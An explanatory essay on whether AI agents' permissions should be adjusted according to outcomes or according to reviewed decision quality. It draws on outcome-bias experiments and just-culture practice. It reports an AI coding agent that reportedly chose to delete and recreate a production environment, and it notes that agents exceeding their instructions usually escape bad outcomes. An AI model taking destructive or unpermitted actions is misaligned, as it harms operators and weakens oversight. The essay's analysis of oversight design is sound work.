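# Should an AI agent's autonomy be adjusted on its outcomes or on the quality of its decisions?

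## Two rules for revising an agent's permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a code interpreter, a company's email or the system that puts new code on a live website. A chatbot might suggest a fix for a bug and stop there, but an agent can write the fix, run the tests, read the failures, try again and release the result to customers. Someone has to decide which of those steps the agent may take on its own.

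An agent's autonomy level is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval. People who deploy agents usually start with tight permissions, then loosen or tighten them as they see how the agent performs. A promotion is a lasting increase in the autonomy level, and a demotion is a lasting decrease.

An outcome rule expands or restricts an agent's permissions based on the results of its actions, while a process rule does so based on reviewers' judgments of how good its decisions were. The two rules usually lead to the same change, but they differ when a sound decision ends badly or a careless one ends well. An agent that acts often enough will produce many cases of both.

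### How people set and move autonomy levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the part the user plays:

| Level | The user's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
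| 3 | Consultant | The agent takes the initiative and asks for preferences and expertise; the user can request changes but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, needs a password, or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The paper illustrates the scheme with one agent that has the same model, tools and request at all five levels. A very capable agent can operate at level 2 because its developers make it consult the user, and a much less capable one can operate at level 5 on a narrow job. Autonomy in this sense also differs from power, since an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy and very little power.

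*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, lists other schemes for grading autonomy, based on the agent's task performance or the agent's own role, and observes that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. The user's role is a more practical measure for setting permissions, since an overseer can change it quickly without changing the model. The five levels are coarse for this purpose, though. An agent might need approval for every change to a customer database and none for changes to a test server, so a promotion can be as small as removing the approval requirement for one action.

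Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates capping the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed, for instance when it gained a tool that can alter a database. How an agent's record of good and bad results should change its level is a separate question, which people often answer informally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they seem to have shifted from approving actions in advance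 to watching and intervening. Anthropic interprets the trend as growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

Organisations are more likely to write the rule down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an outcome rule in use on a cloud provider's network, where agents automatically drop a trust level once their failure rate passes a threshold.

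Restrictions often follow incidents, and people disagree about what happened in them. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times account of an interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Engineers had assigned some changes to Kiro, an AI coding agent, which reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured access role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for production access, and said explicitly that the size of the impact was not the reason.

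A similar dispute arose a few months later over Amazon's retail site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, recounts reports that after several outages, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied that such a requirement exists and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. An outsider cannot tell from either episode, or from the length of an outage, whether an AI tool made a bad decision.

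### Outcomes and decision quality

An outcome is what happened after a decision, including the part due to chance. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, when it chose. The definition includes what the agent could easily have found out because otherwise an agent could be excused for not knowing test results it never opened.

Decision analysts have long separated the quality of a decision from its outcome. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, a glossary by Tom Spradlin of the Decision Analysis Society, describes an outcome as the result of both the chosen alternative and uncertainties that nobody controls. Someone who wins the lottery gets a good outcome, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. Spradlin recommends judging a decision on the alternatives, information, values and logic available at the time.

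The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates this with poker. The right play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, so a player who always plays correctly still loses many hands. Poker players call it "resulting" when someone condemns a play because it lost. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for rating the same decision differently because of a result that adds no information about it.

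The same guide gives four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, fits the values of the person or organisation it serves, is practical, and leaves room to change course when new information arrives. A purely technical review is most likely to miss practicality. For example, releasing a flawless software change during the busiest hour of the year may still be a bad decision.

### An agent that deploys software

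Suppose a company uses an agent to put software changes on its live website. Agents already do work of this kind: when Anthropic sorted nearly a million tool calls into clusters, deploying bug fixes and patches to production web applications was among those with the higher average risk. For each change the agent has three options. It can run the checks and deploy, it can wait for a person's approval, or it can skip the checks and deploy at once. An outage costs 100 units, and the other figures, invented for easy arithmetic, are these:

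| Choice | Gain | Chance of an outage | Average loss from outages | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the checks and deploy | 5 | 2% | 2 | +3 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Skip the checks and deploy | 6 | 6% | 6 | 0 |

Expected value is the average result over many repetitions. Waiting for approval is the safest choice, but the delay removes most of the gain. Skipping the checks saves a little time, which is worth one extra unit, but outages cancel that benefit. Running the checks and then deploying has the highest expected value of the three, though it still causes an outage one time in fifty.

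A sound or unsound decision can meet a good or bad result, which makes four combinations. Here they are for an agent that always runs the checks and another that always skips them, with 100 deployments each:

| | The site stays up | The site goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Checks run (sound) | 98: sound decision, good result | 2: unlucky failure |
| Checks skipped (unsound) | 94: lucky success | 6: unsound decision, bad result |

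An unlucky failure is a sound decision that ended badly, and a lucky success is an unsound one that ended well. Someone who looks only at results can't tell whether a decision was sound. That takes a decision record, meaning the saved instructions, tool outputs, permissions and options the agent had when it chose. In this table, 94 of the 192 clean deployments are lucky successes. They also look slightly better than the careful ones, because when nothing breaks, an unchecked deployment brings in 6 units instead of 5.

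Now apply the simplest outcome rule, "demote after any outage", over 20 deployments. If each deployment succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that a careful agent gets through all 20 without an outage is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

So the rule demotes about 33% of careful agents. For the careless agent the same sum gives

0.94^20 ≈ 0.29

and the rule spares about 29% of careless ones. The spared careless agent ends with 120 units, ahead of the 100 that a careful agent earns on a clean run, even though on average 20 careful deployments are worth 60 units and 20 careless ones nothing.

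The rule does distinguish the two groups to some extent, since it demotes about 71% of careless agents and only 33% of careful ones. Changing the trial's length mostly reduces one error while increasing the other. Over 5 deployments, the rule demotes only 10% of careful agents but fails to demote 73% of careless ones. Over 50, it fails to demote just 5% of careless agents but demotes 64% of careful ones.

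### Three jobs for one adjustment

How bad it is to demote a third of careful agents depends on what the demotion is for. A cut in permissions may aim to limit harm now, to act on a revised estimate of the agent, or to teach the agent something. People tend to use a single adjustment for all three purposes, though each needs different evidence.

Limiting harm requires the least evidence about the agent. If the site has just gone down and nobody knows why, the next deployment may make things worse, whether a person or an agent makes it. The fitting response is a temporary hold, a short restriction while people examine the incident, with no verdict on the agent. The danger may have nothing to do with the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways in which an agent's authority can become inappropriate even though the agent hasn't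 changed: a system it depends on degrades, a security control fails, or conditions drift outside those in which the agent was evaluated.

How fast and how firmly to act should depend on the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes an immediate, pre-arranged response for urgent cases and more time to reassign the work where the situation allows it. It also proposes stricter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than over reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Under the example's ordinary figures, sending a careful agent's deployments to a person for approval loses 1.5 units per deployment, while a second outage would lose 100. One outage is therefore ample evidence to justify requiring approval for a few days, since doing so could prevent another.

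A lasting demotion based on a revised estimate is a prediction that the agent will make worse decisions in future than the overseer had expected. The evidence for it must therefore be something that careless agents produce more often than careful ones. Outages qualify, but only weakly, because careful agents have them too. A decision record showing that the agent skipped the checks is much stronger evidence, and it is just as strong if the site stayed up. The evidence must also concern the agent now in service. If the developer replaced the underlying model last week, much of the old record describes a different system.

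Changing permissions can teach an agent only if its later behaviour changes through training, stored memory or selection among versions. Otherwise, a demotion only reduces the agent's permissions, though its developers may learn something from it. When the agent does learn, the adjustment must depend on the conduct that ought to change. Demoting a learning agent because a checked deployment went wrong penalises the choice that was worth +3.

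Confusion arises when a measure taken for one purpose starts to serve another. For example, an overseer might reasonably withdraw an agent's deployment rights at three in the morning as a precaution. If nobody has restored them three months later, a new manager may take the restriction as proof that the agent is unreliable. Amazon's peer-review requirement shows that the purposes can be kept separate. The company tightened access to its production systems while maintaining that the AI tool was not at fault, and those positions are consistent whether or not its account of the incident is right.

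### The case for each rule

Managers faced this choice with their staff long before AI agents existed. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock treat it as a dilemma common to private firms and public bodies, which can hold staff accountable for their efforts or their results. They find deficiencies in both systems.

One argument for an outcome rule is that it tracks what the company wants, which is a working website. Outages are easy to count, and two people who count them will usually get the same number. An agent can't excuse an outage with a diligent-looking log. The overseer doesn't need to know how the job ought to be done, so the agent is free to find a better method than the one on the reviewer's checklist. Experiments on people offer some support. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van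 Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues at once. Holding them accountable for their process improved their judgement in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not carry over to more complex ones. Luck also matters less as results accumulate. Suppose a careful agent averages 10 outages over 500 deployments and a careless one averages 30. Chance will rarely hide a gap that large, so an outcome rule that compares rates over a long run can do far better than one that reacts to any single outage.

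A process rule judges an agent on the choices it controls rather than on the luck that follows. Each deployment leaves a decision to inspect, so 20 deployments give a reviewer 20 pieces of evidence, whereas a careful agent's expected number of outages over the same period is 0.4. A reviewer can also catch skipped checks before any outage has happened. Waiting for results to reveal a careless agent can be ruinous, since its 30 outages would cost 3,000 units. The National Academies guide reports that some management writers call outcomes irrelevant to decision quality, and the transport officials it draws on add that a good process is easier to defend to legislators and the press. But a process rule is only as good as its reviewers, who have to distinguish sound decisions from those that only look sound on paper, and who often know the outcome before they start reading.

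## How knowing the result distorts a reviewer's judgement

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out are often right to use that knowledge. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, discuss an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a patient's bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed and in others no harm followed, and the ending changed how responsible the nurses thought the colleague was. The nurses may have been reasoning well, because a fall suggests that the patient was confused or sleeping badly, which the colleague could have noticed even though the description didn't mention it.

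An experiment can show that reviewers are making a mistake only if they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Otherwise, they could reasonably infer something about the decision from its result. If reviewers with all this information still rate the decision differently depending on the result, they are showing outcome bias.

People who know a result also tend to believe it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people short scenarios with several possible endings. He told some of them which ending had happened, then asked what probability people who hadn't been told would give it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities those people gave.

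Baron and Hershey stated the odds so they could test whether results affect ratings even when nobody can be wrong about them. Overseers of AI agents are rarely given the odds. A deployment log, for example, seldom includes the chance of an outage, so a reviewer who knows that one happened can overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, then mark the decision down further because it happened.

### One operation with two endings

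Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In the first, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version of the case the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

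The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the ending, the average gap was 0.70 points. The design probably understates the effect, because each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had given higher ratings after good outcomes. Four of the eight wrongly said that they hadn't taken the outcome into account.

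The effect also appeared in another of the experiments, which used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. That makes it harder to explain the effect by saying that the students didn't believe the 8%, or thought a real physician would know more than the case described. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of a gamble he turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the certain $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An AI agent that waits for approval may likewise look timid once the change it held back turns out to be harmless.

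The original estimate for the bypass operation was imprecise because it came from only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Dividing that gap by the typical spread of individual ratings gives an effect size, d, of 1.10, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77.

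Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count. They showed the bias too (d = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 0.21 to 1.08. In every group, the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count. So an organisation that wants its reviewers to disregard results can't assume that they already agree they should.

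Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead. Participants who had read about a success were more inclined to say yes (4.04 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale). The standardised effect was less than half the size of the effect on ratings of the decision itself. Asking what other people would have done may therefore weaken outcome bias, but the answer still depends partly on the result.

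Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the gap could come from successes raising the rating, deaths lowering it, or both.

Baron and Hershey mainly suggest that people do this because they overuse a sensible rule. When you know little about how someone made a decision, a bad result is a fair sign of a bad decision, but people keep applying the rule even after they have learned everything there is to know. A result may also draw attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, so that a death makes people give more weight to the risk of death. Baron and Hershey found evidence of this for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about medical tests. A few participants treated luck as a personal trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

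### Who gets to choose next time

Demoting an agent means deciding who may act in future, which goes beyond rating a past decision. Baron and Hershey came closer to testing that kind of decision in two further experiments. In the first, 29 people predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The instructions said that other staff carried out the operations, so a death could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Among participants who said outcomes should not affect the prediction, a good outcome raised it by an average of 3.4 points. The effect was small, and the two predictions were the same in 62% of the pairs.

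In the second experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mix of the two. The classmate drew once from each deck, and either both draws won or both lost. Before and after learning the results, the students said whether they would let the classmate make the next two choices, and how much they would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it.

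| First deck chosen | Result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | Both draws won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery | Both draws lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary | Both draws won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary | Both draws lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most students didn't change their minds. Of those who did, 18 out of 19 trusted the classmate more after two wins, and 20 out of 25 trusted the classmate less after two losses.

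The results gave the students no reason to withdraw their trust. When the mystery deck came first, the results even slightly favoured trusting the classmate more in the version that lost. A red card from an unknown deck is a sign that it holds many red cards, so the classmate should have stayed with it, but switched. After a black card, switching was the right move. The classmate therefore chose better in the version that lost, but the students still withdrew their trust there. The experiment's weakness is that the money and the classmate were imaginary.

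### Paying to punish bad luck

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, used real money and let people act on their judgements. They recruited 266 people at two universities and paired them, one as a kind of employer and the other as a worker. A round went like this:

1. The employer starts with $7 and one winning number on a six-sided die. She gets another $6 if a winning number comes up.
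2. The worker starts with $13 and can buy her up to four more winning numbers, at 50 cents each. This is his effort.
3. The employer sees exactly how many he bought.
4. A computer rolls the die, and the employer sees whether she has won.
5. She can cut the worker's earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for every dollar she takes away.

Each session ran for 13 rounds, with a new anonymous partner every time, so nobody could build a reputation. The employer knew the worker's effort before the die roll, so she learned nothing more about it from the roll. A rational employer who wanted to punish laziness would look only at how many numbers he had bought.

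The employers responded to effort, but also to luck. The average cut was $1.99 for a worker who bought no numbers and lost the roll. Each number the worker bought reduced the cut by 36 cents, and a winning roll reduced it by 67 cents. By those estimates, a worker who bought three numbers and lost would give up about 91 cents, while one who bought two and won would give up about 60. Bad luck cost a worker as much as buying almost two fewer numbers, a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations.

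In a second version, the employer decided on the cut before seeing the roll. Each number the worker bought now reduced the cut by 57 cents instead of 36. The paper's introduction describes this as doubling the response to effort, but the estimates give an increase of 58%, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08, meaning that if hiding the roll had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time). The experiment clearly shows that employers punished bad luck, but it only suggests that hiding the roll made them pay more attention to effort, which is the main reason to hide results from reviewers.

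In a third version, employers could choose whether to see the roll before deciding. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay 25 cents to look. Their punishments then hardly depended on effort, as each extra number reduced the worker's punishment by just 7 cents. Few people seem to avoid information that they don't expect to mislead them.

An independent reviewer, who hasn't lost $6 on the roll, may still be swayed by the result. Brownback and Kuhn tested this with 99 people online, who had no stake in the roll and paid for punishments out of a small sum of their own. Relative to their response to effort, they punished bad luck as heavily as the employers did, treating it like a fall in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. This also weakens another innocent explanation of the employers' behaviour, that those who had lost were simply evening out the money, because the outsiders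 were poorer than both players whatever the roll.

Another 100 people saw the worker's effort and luck in one round, then guessed how many numbers he bought on average across all 13 rounds, with a $1 bonus for getting within 0.1. Good luck raised their guesses by 0.16, and each number he had bought in that round raised them by 0.46. Effort mattered much more, but luck shouldn't have mattered at all. A lasting demotion also depends on a prediction of general behaviour. After an outage, an overseer may think the agent is a bit careless in general, even after reading a complete and blameless record of its decisions.

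The workers seem to have understood this. In a version where workers saw the roll first and chose whether to show it to the employer, they revealed good luck 85% of the time and bad luck 46% of the time. Of those with good luck, 64% would pay 25 cents to show it, and 40% of those with bad luck turned down 25 cents so they could keep it hidden. Revealing good luck reduced the punishment by about 44 cents. Revealing bad luck made no clear difference, possibly because employers who weren't shown the roll already assumed it was bad.

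These workers were people, so the result doesn't show that AI agents would do the same. But people also choose which results go into a vendor's case study or a team's request for wider permissions. They can leave a misleading impression without saying anything false if they mention successful deployments more readily than failed ones.

Experiments with financial advisers found the same bias. Clients who knew exactly how much an adviser had put into a risky asset, and what its odds were, still paid the adviser more when the asset happened to do well. Clients who had first said how much risk they wanted were more satisfied with an adviser who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and didn't. This is worrying for anyone overseeing AI agents, because an agent that exceeds its instructions will usually do so without a bad outcome.

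### Experts and real stakes

Students and online volunteers might be easier to sway than professionals, who know their field. Hospitals and companies also have good reason to judge their staff correctly. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, but that thinking about one's professional identity strengthens it.

The evidence on expert reviewers comes from medicine. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases of patient injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case and judged whether the care had been appropriate.

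Changing an injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The pattern was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This study is probably the closest parallel to reading an incident report about an AI agent, although it doesn't rule out a rational use of the result as firmly as the dice do. The reviewers had a summary of each case and no stated odds. An experienced anaesthesiologist might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury reflected some failing the summary had left out, much as the nurses may have done with the bed rail. That suspicion was wrong here because the researchers had invented half of the endings, but the reviewers didn't know that. The study shows that experts reading the same summary will reach different verdicts if someone changes the ending, but it's less certain that all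 of them were being irrational.

Researchers who study real careers can't make up the outcomes, so they look for outcomes decided mostly by chance. A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point, so a sensible coach would learn about the same from either game. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional American football coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. A later version of the paper finds the same among professional basketball coaches. The basketball coaches also changed their strategy more after losses that were expected or due to factors outside the team's control.

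Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports that the basketball data covered more than 20,000 games. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that every coach showed the pattern, and that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. *Replication* (2023), a follow-up study, confirmed the pattern in men's professional basketball and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

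The coaches overreacted to close losses, but they also changed too little after close wins, especially in games they should have won easily. For an overseer of AI agents, the second mistake is harder to notice, because an outage prompts an investigation while a deployment that nearly brought the site down is usually recorded as a success.

Company boards make a decision more like a demotion when they choose whether to keep a chief executive. In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Raphael Flepp of the University of Zurich describes a study of 1,500 listed American companies from 1993 to 2018. Flepp compared firms whose shareholders had made a tiny gain over the year with firms whose shareholders had made a tiny loss. Chief executives can't control returns precisely enough to determine which of the two occurs, so the difference is a matter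 of luck.

In an average year, boards forced out 2.9% of chief executives. Those whose firms had barely gained were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs than those whose firms had barely lost, which roughly halves the risk. There was a similar gap between those whose firms had just beaten the S&P 500 share index and those whose firms had just missed it. Over the years, boards paid less attention to whether a firm had gained or lost and more to whether it had beaten the index. This was a better measure of performance, since comparing a firm with the market removes some of the luck, but boards still treated tiny differences around an arbitrary line as meaningful.

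When the margin is narrow, it is hard to argue that the result is strong evidence about the coach or the chief executive. There may still be sensible reasons to react to it. A board might dismiss a chief executive after a small loss because shareholders are angry, without thinking any less of that person's judgement, and a coach might change the line-up so that the owner sees something being done. Overseers of AI agents will face the same pressure after a public outage.

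Brownback and Kuhn cite a 2001 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which companies punished chief executives for market shocks. The companies were more likely to punish competent but unlucky executives than incompetent but lucky ones. Expertise and high stakes may reduce outcome bias in some settings, but they don't remove it.

### When a machine made the decision

In all of these experiments, people judged other people. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from more than 80 experiments that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and give more weight to intentions when they judge humans (summarised in Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022, *Why people judge humans differently from machines*).

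Their own experiment gave 625 people in Britain nine short stories about Alice, who was a person for some participants and a machine for the rest. In one story, Alice is responsible for a town of 10,000 people as a tsunami approaches. She can save half of them for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. She tries to save everyone, fails, and many people die. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings:

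wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × harm × intention

With each rating running from 0 to 1, the estimates for machines were a = 0.199, b = 0.334, c = 0.216 and d = 0.158. For humans they were 0.161, 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226. Putting two extreme cases into the equation makes the difference easier to see:

| | Wrongness if a machine did it | Wrongness if a person did it |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful, entirely unintended | 0.53 | 0.37 |
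| Harmless, entirely intended | 0.42 | 0.53 |

If the same holds for overseers, their judgement of AI agents would suffer in both of the cases where results mislead. An outage after a properly checked deployment is harmful and unintended, so they would blame an AI agent for it more than they would blame a human engineer. Deliberately skipping the checks with no ill effects is harmless and intended, so they would blame the AI agent less than the engineer.

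I would not put much weight on this yet, though, because the participants rated the harm themselves and nobody compared the same decision with a good outcome and a bad one.

The equation shows that people who thought an action more harmful also thought it more wrong, and that the link was stronger for machines. This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which only luck varies, and it concerns moral wrongness rather than decision quality.

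The gap between how people judge machines and how they judge humans can also change. Zhang and colleagues varied how they described the machine. When participants saw it as more able to plan and act, they judged it more like they judged people. Describing it as able to feel had no such effect. AI agents are designed to plan and act, so overseers may judge them more like colleagues than like faulty equipment.

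Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied the permission choices people made for AI agents in imaginary scenarios. They had about 200 people train a futuristic personal assistant by deciding which data it could share. For each item, participants could answer "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". In 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need, as an agent would if it requested a passport number to book a domestic flight.

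On the questions without a mistake, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% on the questions with one. Some of that rise may be because they had only 5 chances to choose it on the questions with a mistake, instead of 15. The fall in the share who never chose "never share", from 32% to 21.2%, is more convincing, because having fewer chances would tend to raise that share too.

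Restricting the assistant's permissions was a reasonable response to its mistake, not outcome bias. The mistake was visible in the request itself, so it was evidence about the quality of the assistant's decisions, and the scenarios included no data leak or other bad result. Participants did much worse when they missed the mistake. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed the extra data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

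## What just-culture practice asks after an accident

A nurse usually harms nobody by skipping a safety check, and may occasionally harm someone despite following every rule. Many hospitals and airlines try to treat staff fairly in both cases through an approach called just culture, which protects people who report their mistakes but holds them responsible for the risks they choose to take. It is in effect a process rule for people, and organisations have used it long enough to see its problems.

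### From blame to "no blame" and partway back

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote an influential paper on just culture in 2001. In a 2007 interview with AHRQ PSNet, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he describes the older habit in hospitals as "no harm, no foul". Managers went after the last person to touch a patient who came to harm, but tended to overlook mistakes that harmed nobody.

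This was an outcome rule, and it was harmful in practice as well as unfair. An organisation learns about many of its hazards from the people who encounter them, and those people keep quiet if speaking up can end their careers. Reformers in aviation, and later in medicine, therefore tried to protect anyone who reported an error. Since the 1970s, for example, American pilots have been able to report to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, which generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports promptly.

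Under a promise of "no blame", a manager can say little to a surgeon who keeps skipping a check after several warnings. Marx argued that managers control both the system around their staff and which staff choices they accept within it, and should work on both. New Zealand's civil aviation authority had been doing this for about ten years by the time of the interview. European aviation bodies take a similar position. HindSight's *Just Culture Manifesto* calls for fairness and support after an accident unless there was intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

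### Four questions and two tests

Reviewers examine the event before judging the person. In the *Just Culture Case Study Template*, a typical form from the American professional body HCCA, they first ask staff what happened, what normally happens and what the procedure requires. They then build a timeline from interviews and other data, and finally ask why the event occurred.

The middle two questions matter more than they seem to. Suppose an engineer releases a software change without running the required checks, and the website goes down. If the engineer's colleagues all run the checks, the engineer is the exception. But if most of them skip the checks because the test server takes two hours, the problems are a slow server and a rule that most engineers ignore, and restricting one engineer would fix neither.

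In just-culture practice, investigators ask about the individual last. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, has a flowchart for judging a person's behaviour. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* tells investigators to use the flowchart only after they have reviewed the evidence, and to work through it again if new information appears. The NHS's *A just culture guide* goes further, telling managers in Britain's health service that singling out an individual is rarely appropriate because most safety problems have deeper causes.

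When a reviewer does turn to the individual, they apply the substitution test by asking whether a competent peer with the same training, information and time pressure would have done the same. If so, replacing the person would achieve little, since the replacement would probably make the same choice.

The test can excuse a bad habit if "competent peer" just means "typical colleague". Marx puts doctors' compliance with hand washing on ward rounds at close to 50%, so a doctor who doesn't wash his hands is doing what a typical colleague does, and the test would clear him. A reviewer can use the test to tell an individual failing from a shared one, but still has to compare normal practice with the rule and decide which is wrong. Aiyer and colleagues also found that asking about other people's choices does not fully remove outcome bias.

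In the test of intention, reviewers ask whether the person meant to act as they did and whether they knew how dangerous it was. Breaking a rule on purpose doesn't show that the person knew the danger. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, guidance from an American patient-safety organisation, tells reviewers to ask whether the person consciously disregarded a serious risk, which is different from disregarding a policy. Many people who break a policy believe it's safe to do so, and Marx thinks that in medicine they are sometimes right.

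### Console, coach or discipline

The answers sort conduct into three classes, each with its own response:

| Class | What it means | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Swapping two digits of a dose | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice whose risk the person doesn't see, or wrongly thinks justified | Not checking a patient's identity because the nurse "knows" the patient | Coach the person and remove whatever encourages the shortcut |
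| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Operating while drunk | Discipline, up to dismissal |

Suppose three patients get the wrong drug and suffer the same injury. The first nurse misread one of two nearly identical labels, the second skipped the identity check to save time, and the third was drunk. Disciplining the first nurse would not stop the next person from misreading the labels, but changing the labels might. The second nurse has stopped noticing the risk out of habit and needs to be shown it. The third already knew the risk, so explaining it is unlikely to help, and the hospital has to keep that nurse away from patients.

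A drunk nurse who happens to give the right drug should face the same discipline as one who harms a patient, because both took the same risk. Marx considers this the biggest change for most hospitals, and ECRI agrees that the severity of the harm should not affect how managers treat the individual.

Marx and ECRI both think at-risk behaviour does more damage than recklessness, which is rare. A shortcut saves time today, and the harm it might cause is remote, so each success makes it feel safer. Experienced staff are especially prone to this. Colleagues may also reward the shortcut. A nurse waiting for a missing drug will thank the pharmacist who sends it at once, and get impatient with the one who first finds out why it's missing. Marx mentions the surgeon who sees no need for a final check before operating because he has never operated on the wrong part of a patient, though luck could have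 given him the same record.

Managers therefore have to coach before an accident happens, by noticing the shortcut while it still works and talking to the person about why it appeals and what could go wrong.

### Does it make people report more?

The main practical claim for just culture is that people who expect fair treatment will report more errors and near misses. ATCEUC, a European group of air traffic controllers' unions, maintains that people will report mistakes only if their employers treat them fairly. That is plausible, and pilots and controllers are well placed to know, but it is only a reason to expect protected reporting to work. Whether it does work is hard to measure, because a rise in reports could mean that staff have become more open or that they are making more mistakes, and nobody has an independent count of the near misses that went unreported.

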